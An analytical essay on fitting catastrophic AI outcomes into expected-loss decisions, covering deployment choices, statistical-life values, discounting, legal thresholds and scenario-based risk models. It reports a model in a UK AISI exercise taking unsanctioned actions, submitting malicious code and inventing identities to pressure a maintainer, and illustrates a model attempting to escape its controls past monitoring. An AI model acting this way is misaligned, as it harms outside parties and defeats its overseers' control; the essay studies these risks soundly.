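# Quantifying losses from catastrophic AI outcomes for expected-loss decisions

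## Expected loss and why catastrophic AI outcomes are hard to fit into it

Expected loss is a measure for comparing options when nobody can be sure how any of them will turn out. Insurers use it to set premiums, and safety engineers use it to decide which protections are worth paying for. The calculation multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and adds the cost of the option itself:

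> Expected loss of option *a* = C(*a*) + p₁(*a*) × L₁ + p₂(*a*) × L₂ + …

C(*a*) is the cost of option *a* regardless of the outcome, each L is the loss from one outcome, and each p(*a*) is the probability of that outcome under option *a*. In an expected-loss decision, the decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest total.

Expected loss works well for a drug that sometimes damages the liver. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dark Speculation* that doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. The main open question is therefore how often a given dose causes it, which trials and patient records can answer. If, for illustration, the drug injures 1 patient in 10,000 and each injury costs $200,000, the expected loss is $20 per patient. A $5 blood test that prevents four in five injuries would cut that loss to $4, for a total of $9 per patient including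 the test, so the clinic should buy it.

The clinic can trust this answer because its situation repeats. Among a million untested patients, about 100 will fall ill, and chance alone will rarely push the count outside 80 to 120, so the expected loss will be close to the actual loss. The clinic can also detect a bad estimate, because its records will show about 200 cases if the true rate is 1 in 5,000.

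Governments now want risk assessments for AI too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law SB 53 call on developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules mostly leave the method open. Expected loss is an obvious candidate. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) multiplies the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure gets through and does harm, and the average severity of the harm. It then adds the costs of automation and human oversight to get a "total cost", which is expected loss in the sense defined above.

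### The deployment example

The decision considered here begins with a misalignment finding, which is new evidence that a model already in use pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The report found no evidence of resulting harm. The test was run with internet access switched on and the developer's safeguards switched off.

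After a finding like that, a developer can keep the model as it is, restrict it (fewer users, fewer permissions, closer monitoring) or withdraw it. The following invented figures cover one quarter and one kind of catastrophe.

- Keeping the model costs nothing extra and carries a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000.
- Restricting it costs $50 million and cuts the probability to 2 in a million.
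- Withdrawing it costs $500 million and removes the risk.

What the developer should do depends on how large the catastrophe would be.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $52 million | $500 million | Keep |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $70 million | $500 million | Restrict |
| $80 quadrillion | $800 billion | $160 billion | $0.5 billion | Withdraw |

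In the middle row, for instance, restricting leaves a 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $20 million, and the restriction itself costs another $50 million. The loss in the bottom row is the deaths of all 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each. That is a round figure for the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.

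The probabilities are the same in every row, so only the dollar value assigned to the catastrophe changes the developer's choice from doing nothing to giving up $500 million. An error in the probabilities can distort the decision just as much, because expected loss depends only on the product of probability and loss. With the loss kept at $10 trillion, making both probabilities ten times smaller gives exactly the same totals as the top row.

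The example specifies a quarter because the probability depends on the period or unit it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm this year". If the model handles a billion conversations in the quarter, a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the quarter is 1 in 100 trillion per conversation. Over ten years at the same rate, it is about 1 in 2,500.

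The probability also depends on both the model and its setting, as *CENTRY* stresses, so a restriction can lower it without changing the model. The losses here include everyone's. A developer that counted only its own losses could lose no more than the company is worth, so it would keep the model in some cases where the rest of the world would want it gone.

### What the figures take for granted

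There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability such as 1 in 100,000. Analysts can sometimes estimate a probability without such a record. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, they broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated a probability for each and combined them through a logical tree. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method transfers poorly to AI because engineers must specify in advance how a system can fail, and they have no such list for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that realistic test environments are infeasible, and that the steps of a scenario depend on one another in ways that are hard to model.

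Test results fill little of the gap. Nine bad runs in 43 is the rate of misconduct in one exercise under permissive settings, and AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. A real disaster can show how large a loss may be, but it provides very little information about how often to expect one. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah treat that sum as an expected loss, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure turns into harm, and calculate a failure probability of about 0.98 per software deployment. But $440 million is what the firm lost on one bad day, and an expected loss averages over the good days as well.

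Waiting does not help much either. A quarter without catastrophe is 99.999% likely if the true quarterly probability is 1 in 100,000, and still 99.9% likely if the probability is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000. The clinic would have found an error of that size in its records almost at once.

The loss is also hard to quantify, partly because it has no agreed price. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list harms ranging from money lost in cyberattacks to deaths, eroded trust and violated rights, and they doubt that these fit on a common scale. They also warn that a single score can suggest more precision than anyone has. A developer can still put "$10 trillion" in the formula, but another careful person may choose a very different number for the same events, and no measurement will settle which is right.

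The upper limit on losses is also unclear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sort scenarios of lost control over AI by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Their mildest class covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, and their worst covers permanent harm, such as human extinction. Extinction sets a limit on deaths among people now alive, but counting the generations that would have followed gives a far larger loss than $80 quadrillion, and the formula has no rule for how many of those generations to count.

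Whether a loss is permanent matters separately from its size, but the formula gives the same weight to a $10 trillion loss from which the world recovers and a $10 trillion loss that lasts forever. It also treats the quarter as a single choice. A developer who withdraws a model can put it back into service three months later, perhaps knowing more, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The base figures leave out this advantage of withdrawal.

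Finally, the analysis that produced the numbers may be wrong. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that its analysts missed a route to catastrophe, and that if they did, the true probability of catastrophe from keeping the model is 1 in 100. That possibility adds about 1 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe, ten times the original estimate. With $1 trillion at stake, the expected loss from keeping the model rises from $10 million to about $110 million.

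Whether this changes the decision depends on how well the restriction works against the unknown route, which the developer has to judge without being able to describe that route. If the restriction works as well against it as against the known routes, restricting has an expected loss of about $72 million and is now the better choice. If the restriction does nothing against it, the expected loss from restricting is about $152 million, and keeping is still better.

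### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to the possible events, from uncertainty, where they can list the events but have no sound way to attach probabilities. The liver drug is a case of risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI fits neither category, because analysts cannot even complete the list of possible events. Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description. Jackson and colleagues note that specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them.

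People disagree about how much the distinction matters for decisions. One view is that someone has to keep, restrict or withdraw the model, and that any of these choices assumes the probability lies in some range, so they should write the number down. This view has considerable merit, because others can challenge a written number but not a hunch. But writing the number down gives a second developer, who has written 1 in 10 million for the same danger, no reason to reconsider. With $10 trillion at stake, the first developer restricts the model and the second keeps it, although both have followed the expected-loss rule correctly.

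Some estimation is possible even under deep uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues cite a US government exercise that asks insurers for their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Insurers can estimate losses from an event that has never happened if it is described in enough detail. But the exercise specifies the event, including the street corner and the wind speed, and assumes that the bomb goes off, so insurers estimate only the losses, not the probability of the attack.

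### Marginal and total risk

All the calculations so far assume that withdrawing the model removes the danger, but other developers offer similar models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated re-run of AISI's exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

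Marginal risk is the change in the probability of harm caused by one decision, compared with what would happen otherwise. Total risk is the probability of harm from all sources. An expected-loss decision needs the marginal figure, which rivals do not necessarily change. Suppose four other developers each add their own 1 in 100,000 to the quarter's risk. The total is then about 5 in 100,000, and withdrawal lowers it to about 4 in 100,000, the same reduction as before.

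The expected losses change if users of the withdrawn model switch to a rival and part of the danger moves with them. If half of it moves, then at a loss of $80 quadrillion, withdrawing now has an expected loss of about $400 billion. Restricting the model has an expected loss of $160 billion, so it is the better choice as long as the restricted model keeps its users. Withdrawal stops being the better choice once about a fifth of the danger moves to the rival.

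A developer may go further and argue that withdrawal would make things worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy therefore drops an earlier commitment to reduce the company's own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The reasoning is coherent, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in not pausing, and the policy says that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

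*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, argues that when a company relaxes its protections after others have done so, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so each company that relaxes its protections is likely to add to them.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk as a licence for unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion of the post includes an example with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. Together they make disaster 99.2% likely, and if one withdraws, the probability falls only to 96%. Each can truthfully put its marginal risk at about 3 percentage points, although the 80% risk it would pose alone is intolerable. When each developer's probability is as low as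 1 in 100,000, the overlap between developers is negligible, so each one's marginal risk is almost the same as the risk it would pose alone.

Even when probabilities are low, the choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If each release adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of catastrophe and each developer measures only the increase from its own release, ten releases add 1 in 10,000 in total, but no developer reports more than 1 in 100,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. To detect it, a regulator has to estimate the total risk, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes is generally harder to measure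 than the marginal increase.

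## Putting a size on deaths, damage and lost futures

The deployment example uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Officials normally use the VSL to decide on safety measures such as crash barriers and seat belts.

### How economists price a small risk of death

Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year and pays an extra $1,000 a year. On average, the added risk kills one of them each year, and together they earn an extra $10 million. That $10 million is their value of a statistical life (VSL), though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* accordingly treats the VSL as a valuation of reductions in risk, not of life as such.

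Economists estimate the VSL from surveys or from real choices, such as buying a safer car or, most often, taking a dangerous job. When they use job choices, they have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else, and assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. Surveys can describe the risk exactly, but the answers are hypothetical. Respondents also often fail to offer proportionally more money for larger reductions in risk, which casts doubt on scaling the figure up.

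For its 2013 guidance, the department took the advice of a panel of economists and used only recent wage studies based on a full count of fatal workplace injuries. Its analysts found 15 such studies and averaged nine of them, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. They excluded two estimates, of about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. Including both would have raised the average to nearly $13 million.

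The US Department of Transportation adjusts its value of a statistical life for inflation and growth in real incomes. Under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the value is now $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The deployment example uses a round $10 million, but the higher figure would not change the best option in any row of its table.

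### From small risks to the death of everyone

The $80 quadrillion in the deployment example is roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year. People could not pay that much, so it cannot be the amount they would pay to prevent certain extinction.

The calculation goes wrong because willingness to pay does not keep rising in proportion to the risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may well pay $2,000 to remove a risk twice as large. To remove a 1-in-10 risk at the same rate, they would have to pay $1 million, which most people do not have. The US Department of Transportation warns that a constant value of a statistical life is inappropriate once the payment is a substantial part of a person's income. People can pay at most everything they own to avoid certain death, but no sum might be enough to persuade them to accept it.

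An expected-loss decision can often avoid this problem because it doesn't require a price for certain extinction. Keeping the model exposes each person to a small risk of death, 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $10 million, each person would pay $100 to remove that risk. Across eight billion people, this comes to $800 billion, the same expected loss as in the table. The $80 quadrillion figure is therefore a harmless shortcut when the probability is tiny, but it becomes misleading at a probability of 1 in 10.

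But the $100 figure is for Americans. Average output per person worldwide is about a sixth of the US level, and the studies that the department reviewed differ on how the VSL changes with income. If it changes in proportion, the world average is about $1.7 million and total losses would be about $13 quadrillion. If it changes about half as fast, as another estimate suggests, the average is nearer $3.7 million and total losses would be about $30 quadrillion. The department gives every American the same value regardless of income. Extending that rule to the whole world is a moral choice that can't be settled with wage data.

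The $100 also covers only what people would pay to avoid their own deaths. The victim's family and country survive an ordinary fatal accident, but they would not survive extinction. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, sees a major difference even between the deaths of several billion people and the death of everyone. Survivors might rebuild, and wage studies don't measure the value of that chance.

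### Exchange rates hidden in definitions of catastrophe

Many definitions of catastrophe pair a number of casualties with an amount of money. Dividing the money by the casualties gives an implied price per casualty. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which implies $20 million per casualty. An earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis, set the thresholds at 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million per casualty.

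New York's original RAISE Act applied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, sets thresholds of 50 fatalities and $1 billion, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophe differently. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness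 Framework*, so its definition may soon change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied that policy in September.

The lowest implied price per death comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The study's severity scale classes harm as catastrophic above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. Treating those thresholds as equivalent gives $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million for California.

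The choice of price can change the decision. Suppose the catastrophe in the deployment example would kill 1 million people. OpenAI's policy gives no exact numbers, so the table's figures of 3,000 casualties and $300 billion are assumptions.

| Source of the price | Price per casualty | Loss from 1 million deaths | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | $100,000 | $100 billion | Keep |
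| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $14.2 trillion | Restrict |
| California Legislature and New York State Senate | $20 million | $20 trillion | Restrict |
| OpenAI | $100 million | $100 trillion | Restrict |

If each death is valued at $100,000, keeping the model has an expected loss of $1 million, so a $50 million restriction looks wasteful. At $20 million per death, the expected loss is $200 million for keeping the model and $90 million for restricting it.

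A legislator who writes "50 people or $1 billion" wants the law to apply to either kind of disaster and need not think them equally bad, so it would be unfair to read these definitions as considered views on the price of a life. Analysts go wrong when they use the thresholds as units to add different harms together.

The Delphi study's severity scale matches casualties to dollar amounts inconsistently. Its "substantial" level pairs up to 99 casualties with up to $100 million, about $1 million per casualty, while the top of its "severe" level pairs 1 million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm. Two experts who both gave a 10% probability of catastrophe could therefore have meant very different losses.

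The dollar amounts are no easier to compare. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose expected harm as a common unit for company safety thresholds and use the California and New York definitions as benchmarks. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage per year. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. The larger figure includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. They also caution that the $500 billion is an annual total, while California's law counts property damage from a single incident. A thousand attacks costing $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach the legal threshold.

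### Attempts to price extinction

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, made an early attempt to put a dollar value on human extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his cases was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Posner valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and assumed, for illustration, an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. The expected loss was $60 million a year, which he could compare with the accelerator's running costs and scientific benefits.

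About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so Posner's total allows at most $100,000 for each of them, and less if it also covers their descendants. His $600 trillion is about 1/130 of the $80 quadrillion in the deployment example, but the decision stays the same. Even with this low value for extinction, withdrawing the model would have the lowest expected loss, at $500 million, compared with $1.25 billion for restricting it and $6 billion for keeping it.

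Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) uses standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay for their own safety, to assess what a government could justify to those citizens. Shulman and Thornley don't rely on the argument that governments should prevent extinction for the sake of the vast number of people who could live in the future. They think that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would reject.

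Shulman and Thornley proposed measures for the United States that they expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size would save an expected 330,000 lives in a population of 330 million. At the Department of Transportation's 2021 value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, the benefit is about $3.9 trillion. Discounting matters little over ten years, and the figure excludes benefits to future generations and people in other countries. It depends on the 0.1-point estimate, which is a judgement about measures that nobody has tried at this scale.

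The economist Charles Jones brought in the benefits of AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can use AI for *T* years and then stop, keeping its gains. It chooses *T* to maximise

> e^(−0.01*T*) × u(*c*), where *c* = e^(0.1*T*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving *T* years, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and u(*c*) is how good life is at that level. Jones values a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. The answer then depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

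If u(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Society should carry on until the proportional gain in utility from another year, 0.1/(6 + 0.1*T*), falls to the annual extinction risk of 0.01. That takes 40 years. By then, consumption is about 55 times higher and the chance that humanity has died out is 33%.

If instead u(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, extra wealth loses its value faster. Life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. It is best to stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by some 60% and a 4% risk of extinction. Only the assumption about the value of wealth differs between the two cases, since both use the same rates of growth and risk.

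Jones also found that people would accept much larger risks if AI extended their lives. Someone who cared only about the length of their own life would take a one-off risk of almost 50% to double their remaining years. That trade is much less attractive to anyone who cares about people not yet born, because longer lives for the present generation do not replace the generations that extinction would prevent. The formula above has no discount rate and no term for the number of future people.

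In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones set aside the benefits of AI and asked only how much to spend on prevention. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average US output per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending more than 5% of output annually if the money removed the whole risk. The money might remove much less, so Jones varied his assumptions about how effective the spending is. He found that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, he estimated that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

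### Future generations and discounting

The calculations so far give future people little or no weight. Suppose every future century would contain lives worth another $80 quadrillion. The amount this adds to the loss depends heavily on the discount rate, which shrinks a loss for each year that it lies in the future. At 3% a year, all the later centuries add only about $4 quadrillion. At 1% they add $47 quadrillion, and at 0.1% about $760 quadrillion. With no discounting and another million years of humanity, they add $800 quintillion, ten thousand times the value of everyone now alive.

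US guidance on cost-benefit analysis leaves room for disagreement about how to discount effects on later generations. The 2003 version, quoted in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022), suggests discounting in the usual way and adding an explicit discussion of those generations. Its main argument for discounting is that they will be richer. That is a good reason to give less weight to their money, since $1,000 matters less to a rich person, but a poor one to give less weight to their lives, especially since the VSL rises with income.

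Farber reports a consensus among economists that discount rates should decline over time, as a hedge against future people being poorer than expected. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, one dollar of harm a century from now counts as 37 cents today at the lower rate and a tenth of a cent at the higher one. The average is about 18.5 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. Over ten years the same averaging gives about 3.5%, because the lower rate has less influence on the average when the harm is closer.

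Choosing a discount rate doesn't settle whether it is a loss if people are never born. Some philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, extinction harms the people who die but not those who would have been born later. Phillips-Robins finds the opposite view at least plausible, but treats extinction and lesser catastrophes together because policies against one usually guard against the other.

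Shulman and Thornley discuss an exception, a refuge where a small group could survive a global disaster and rebuild. A refuge for 1,000 people does almost nothing for the present population, so its benefits would probably be less than its cost in a VSL calculation, even though it might save every later generation. They suggest governments could still fund such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people.

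### Losses without a price

A lasting dictatorship could arise without mass death, and people could lose control of AI systems without dying or going hungry. Neither outcome alone would count as catastrophic under the California and New York laws. In the New York State Senate text, a model evading its developer's control counts only if the incident could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

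An analyst can convert these losses into money by first equating them with a number of deaths. The Delphi study puts global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as 1 million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that more than 100 million might be closer. At $10 million per death, the loss is $10 trillion for 1 million deaths and $1 quadrillion for 100 million. In the deployment example, the developer would restrict the model at the lower figure and withdraw it at the higher one. Neither figure is based on market prices. Surveys could ask what people would pay to avoid permanent dictatorship, but respondents already have trouble scaling their answers for ordinary risks, and most of the people who would live under the dictatorship cannot answer.

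A report could avoid converting every harm into money by listing deaths in one column, financial damage in another and lost rights in a third, so that a doubtful price isn't hidden in a total. But a harm without a column tends to be left out. The Delphi study's scale had ten areas of harm but none for harm to AI systems themselves. Its organisers told the experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. Similarly, OpenAI estimates probability and severity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its work on manipulation, including election interference, is still at an early stage.

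Separate columns also don't settle the final choice. In the deployment example, withdrawing the model has the lowest harm in every column but the highest cost. Anyone who decides that $500 million is too much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of dictatorship has implicitly put an upper limit on the dollar value of preventing one.

Ranking outcomes avoids numbers, but a ranking cannot be combined with probabilities. An official who is sure that permanent dictatorship is worse than a $1 trillion cyberattack still cannot tell from that ranking whether a 1-in-100,000 chance of the dictatorship is worse than a 1-in-1,000 chance of the attack. If the official insisted that dictatorship is worse than any financial loss, they would have to pay any amount to reduce its probability even slightly.

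Phillips-Robins recommends presenting numbers together with a written argument, because he is wary of relying on numbers alone when tiny probabilities multiply enormous losses. For losses without a price, this suggests using a wide range in the formula and stating the judgement behind each end. If the same option wins across the whole range, the missing price does not affect the decision. When the best option changes within the range, as with the two values for dictatorship, the decision depends on a moral and political judgement that a developer has no special authority to make.

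### Whose loss counts

All these sums are losses to society, but bankruptcy caps the developer's own loss. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion. If it keeps the model, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing at most that amount, so its expected private loss is at most $5 million. Restricting the model would cost $50 million and still leave an expected private loss of $1 million. The company therefore does best by keeping the model, whether the catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion or $80 quadrillion.

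Extinction would also kill the owners and managers, but this hardly changes the expected private loss. Valuing a thousand of their lives at $10 million each adds $10 billion to the private loss, or $100,000 after multiplying by the probability.

Legal penalties do not close the gap either. Under the New York State Senate text, a large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or following its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines do not grow with the damage, and they are small next to a $50 million restriction. Victims can still sue under other laws, but they can collect only while the company has money. The New York law also excludes falls in share values from its definition of damage, so a model that caused trillions of dollars in stock market losses would not reach the threshold through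 those losses alone.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI pays for that computing, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The experts in the Delphi study saw the same mismatch across AI risks generally, judging developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them and users and the general public most exposed.

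The cost of withdrawal also depends on whose losses are counted. If $400 million of the $500 million is revenue that rival companies would gain, the cost to society may be nearer $100 million. With a $10 trillion catastrophe, withdrawal would then be almost as good as restricting the model, which has an expected loss of $70 million, although some of the danger might move to the rivals along with the customers. But users often value a service at more than they pay for it, and the developer's accounts leave out that loss.

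Governments can also draw the boundary too narrowly. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a catastrophe that killed 1 million people spread evenly around the world would kill about 42,000 Americans. At $10 million per death, that is a loss of about $420 billion. A US government that counted only those deaths would calculate an expected loss of about $4 million and let the developer keep the model. If it counted all 1 million deaths, the loss would be $10 trillion, and it would want the model restricted.

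## Building a loss estimate from scenarios

The deployment example assumes that keeping the model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. A real developer would have to estimate that figure. One way is to break the route to catastrophe into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

Nuclear engineers built a loss estimate from scenarios on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). Until the mid-1960s, US regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. Then experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the barriers. The case for safety now depended on showing that such an accident was very unlikely, so regulators needed probabilities.

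Critics attacked the study's numbers, and in early 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings. But the study had also found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, while regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures. A few weeks after the Commission's decision, a series of minor faults led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Breaking possible accidents into parts had taught engineers something useful, even though the study's estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

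The non-profit SaferAI wants to bring this approach to AI. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out six steps, which SaferAI first applied to cyberattacks.

### From a scenario to annual damage

The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's researchers started with 560 combinations of types of attacker, target and attack. They dropped those that were implausible, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and kept nine. These range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a government stealing weapons designs.

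The second step splits each scenario into factors:

> Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Splitting the estimate into factors separates the ways AI could add to the damage. AI might bring in new criminals, let each one attack more often, help more attacks succeed or make each successful attack more damaging. The chance of success is split further into stages that must all succeed, and experts judge each stage assuming the previous one succeeded. If either of two independent routes would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so two routes that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance.

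The developer in the deployment example could split its own figure in the same way. Suppose it expects the model to make 0.1 serious attempts per quarter to escape its controls. One attempt in 10 gets past monitoring, 1 in 10 of those gains the outside access it needs, and 1 in 100 of those ends in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per quarter. If the restriction improves monitoring so that only 1 attempt in 50 gets past, the probability falls to 2 in a million, as in the base figures. The developer can test its monitoring directly, but it could never test the overall probability that way.

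The third step estimates the damage without AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) work through a ransomware scenario in which a gang of about ten people locks and steals a small company's data and demands payment. They start with about 700 affiliates of the main ransomware operations and assume that roughly 200 are gangs of the right size. They assume that 40% of these gangs target small companies, that 40% of those use this form of extortion, and that 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Some of the fractions come from industry reports, which often conflict, and others are the researchers' own guesses.

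An outside expert reviews each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

The fourth step is to choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. An indicator has to leave room for improvement, or it can't be used to measure how much more dangerous the next model is than the last. Cybench had room in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of it. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator.

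In the fifth step, experts estimate what AI adds. They imagine an AI that can reliably solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty, then give a new value for each factor.

The sixth step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

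The spread shows how unsure the experts are about average annual damage. It leaves out variation from year to year, so it can't show how bad the worst year in fifty would be. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme losses are large enough to dominate the average. They recommend modelling those extremes separately.

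### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make as many as 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a group discussion. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. To test this method, Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the humans had estimated.

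The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

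Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model given different job descriptions. The humans also made mistakes. One put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

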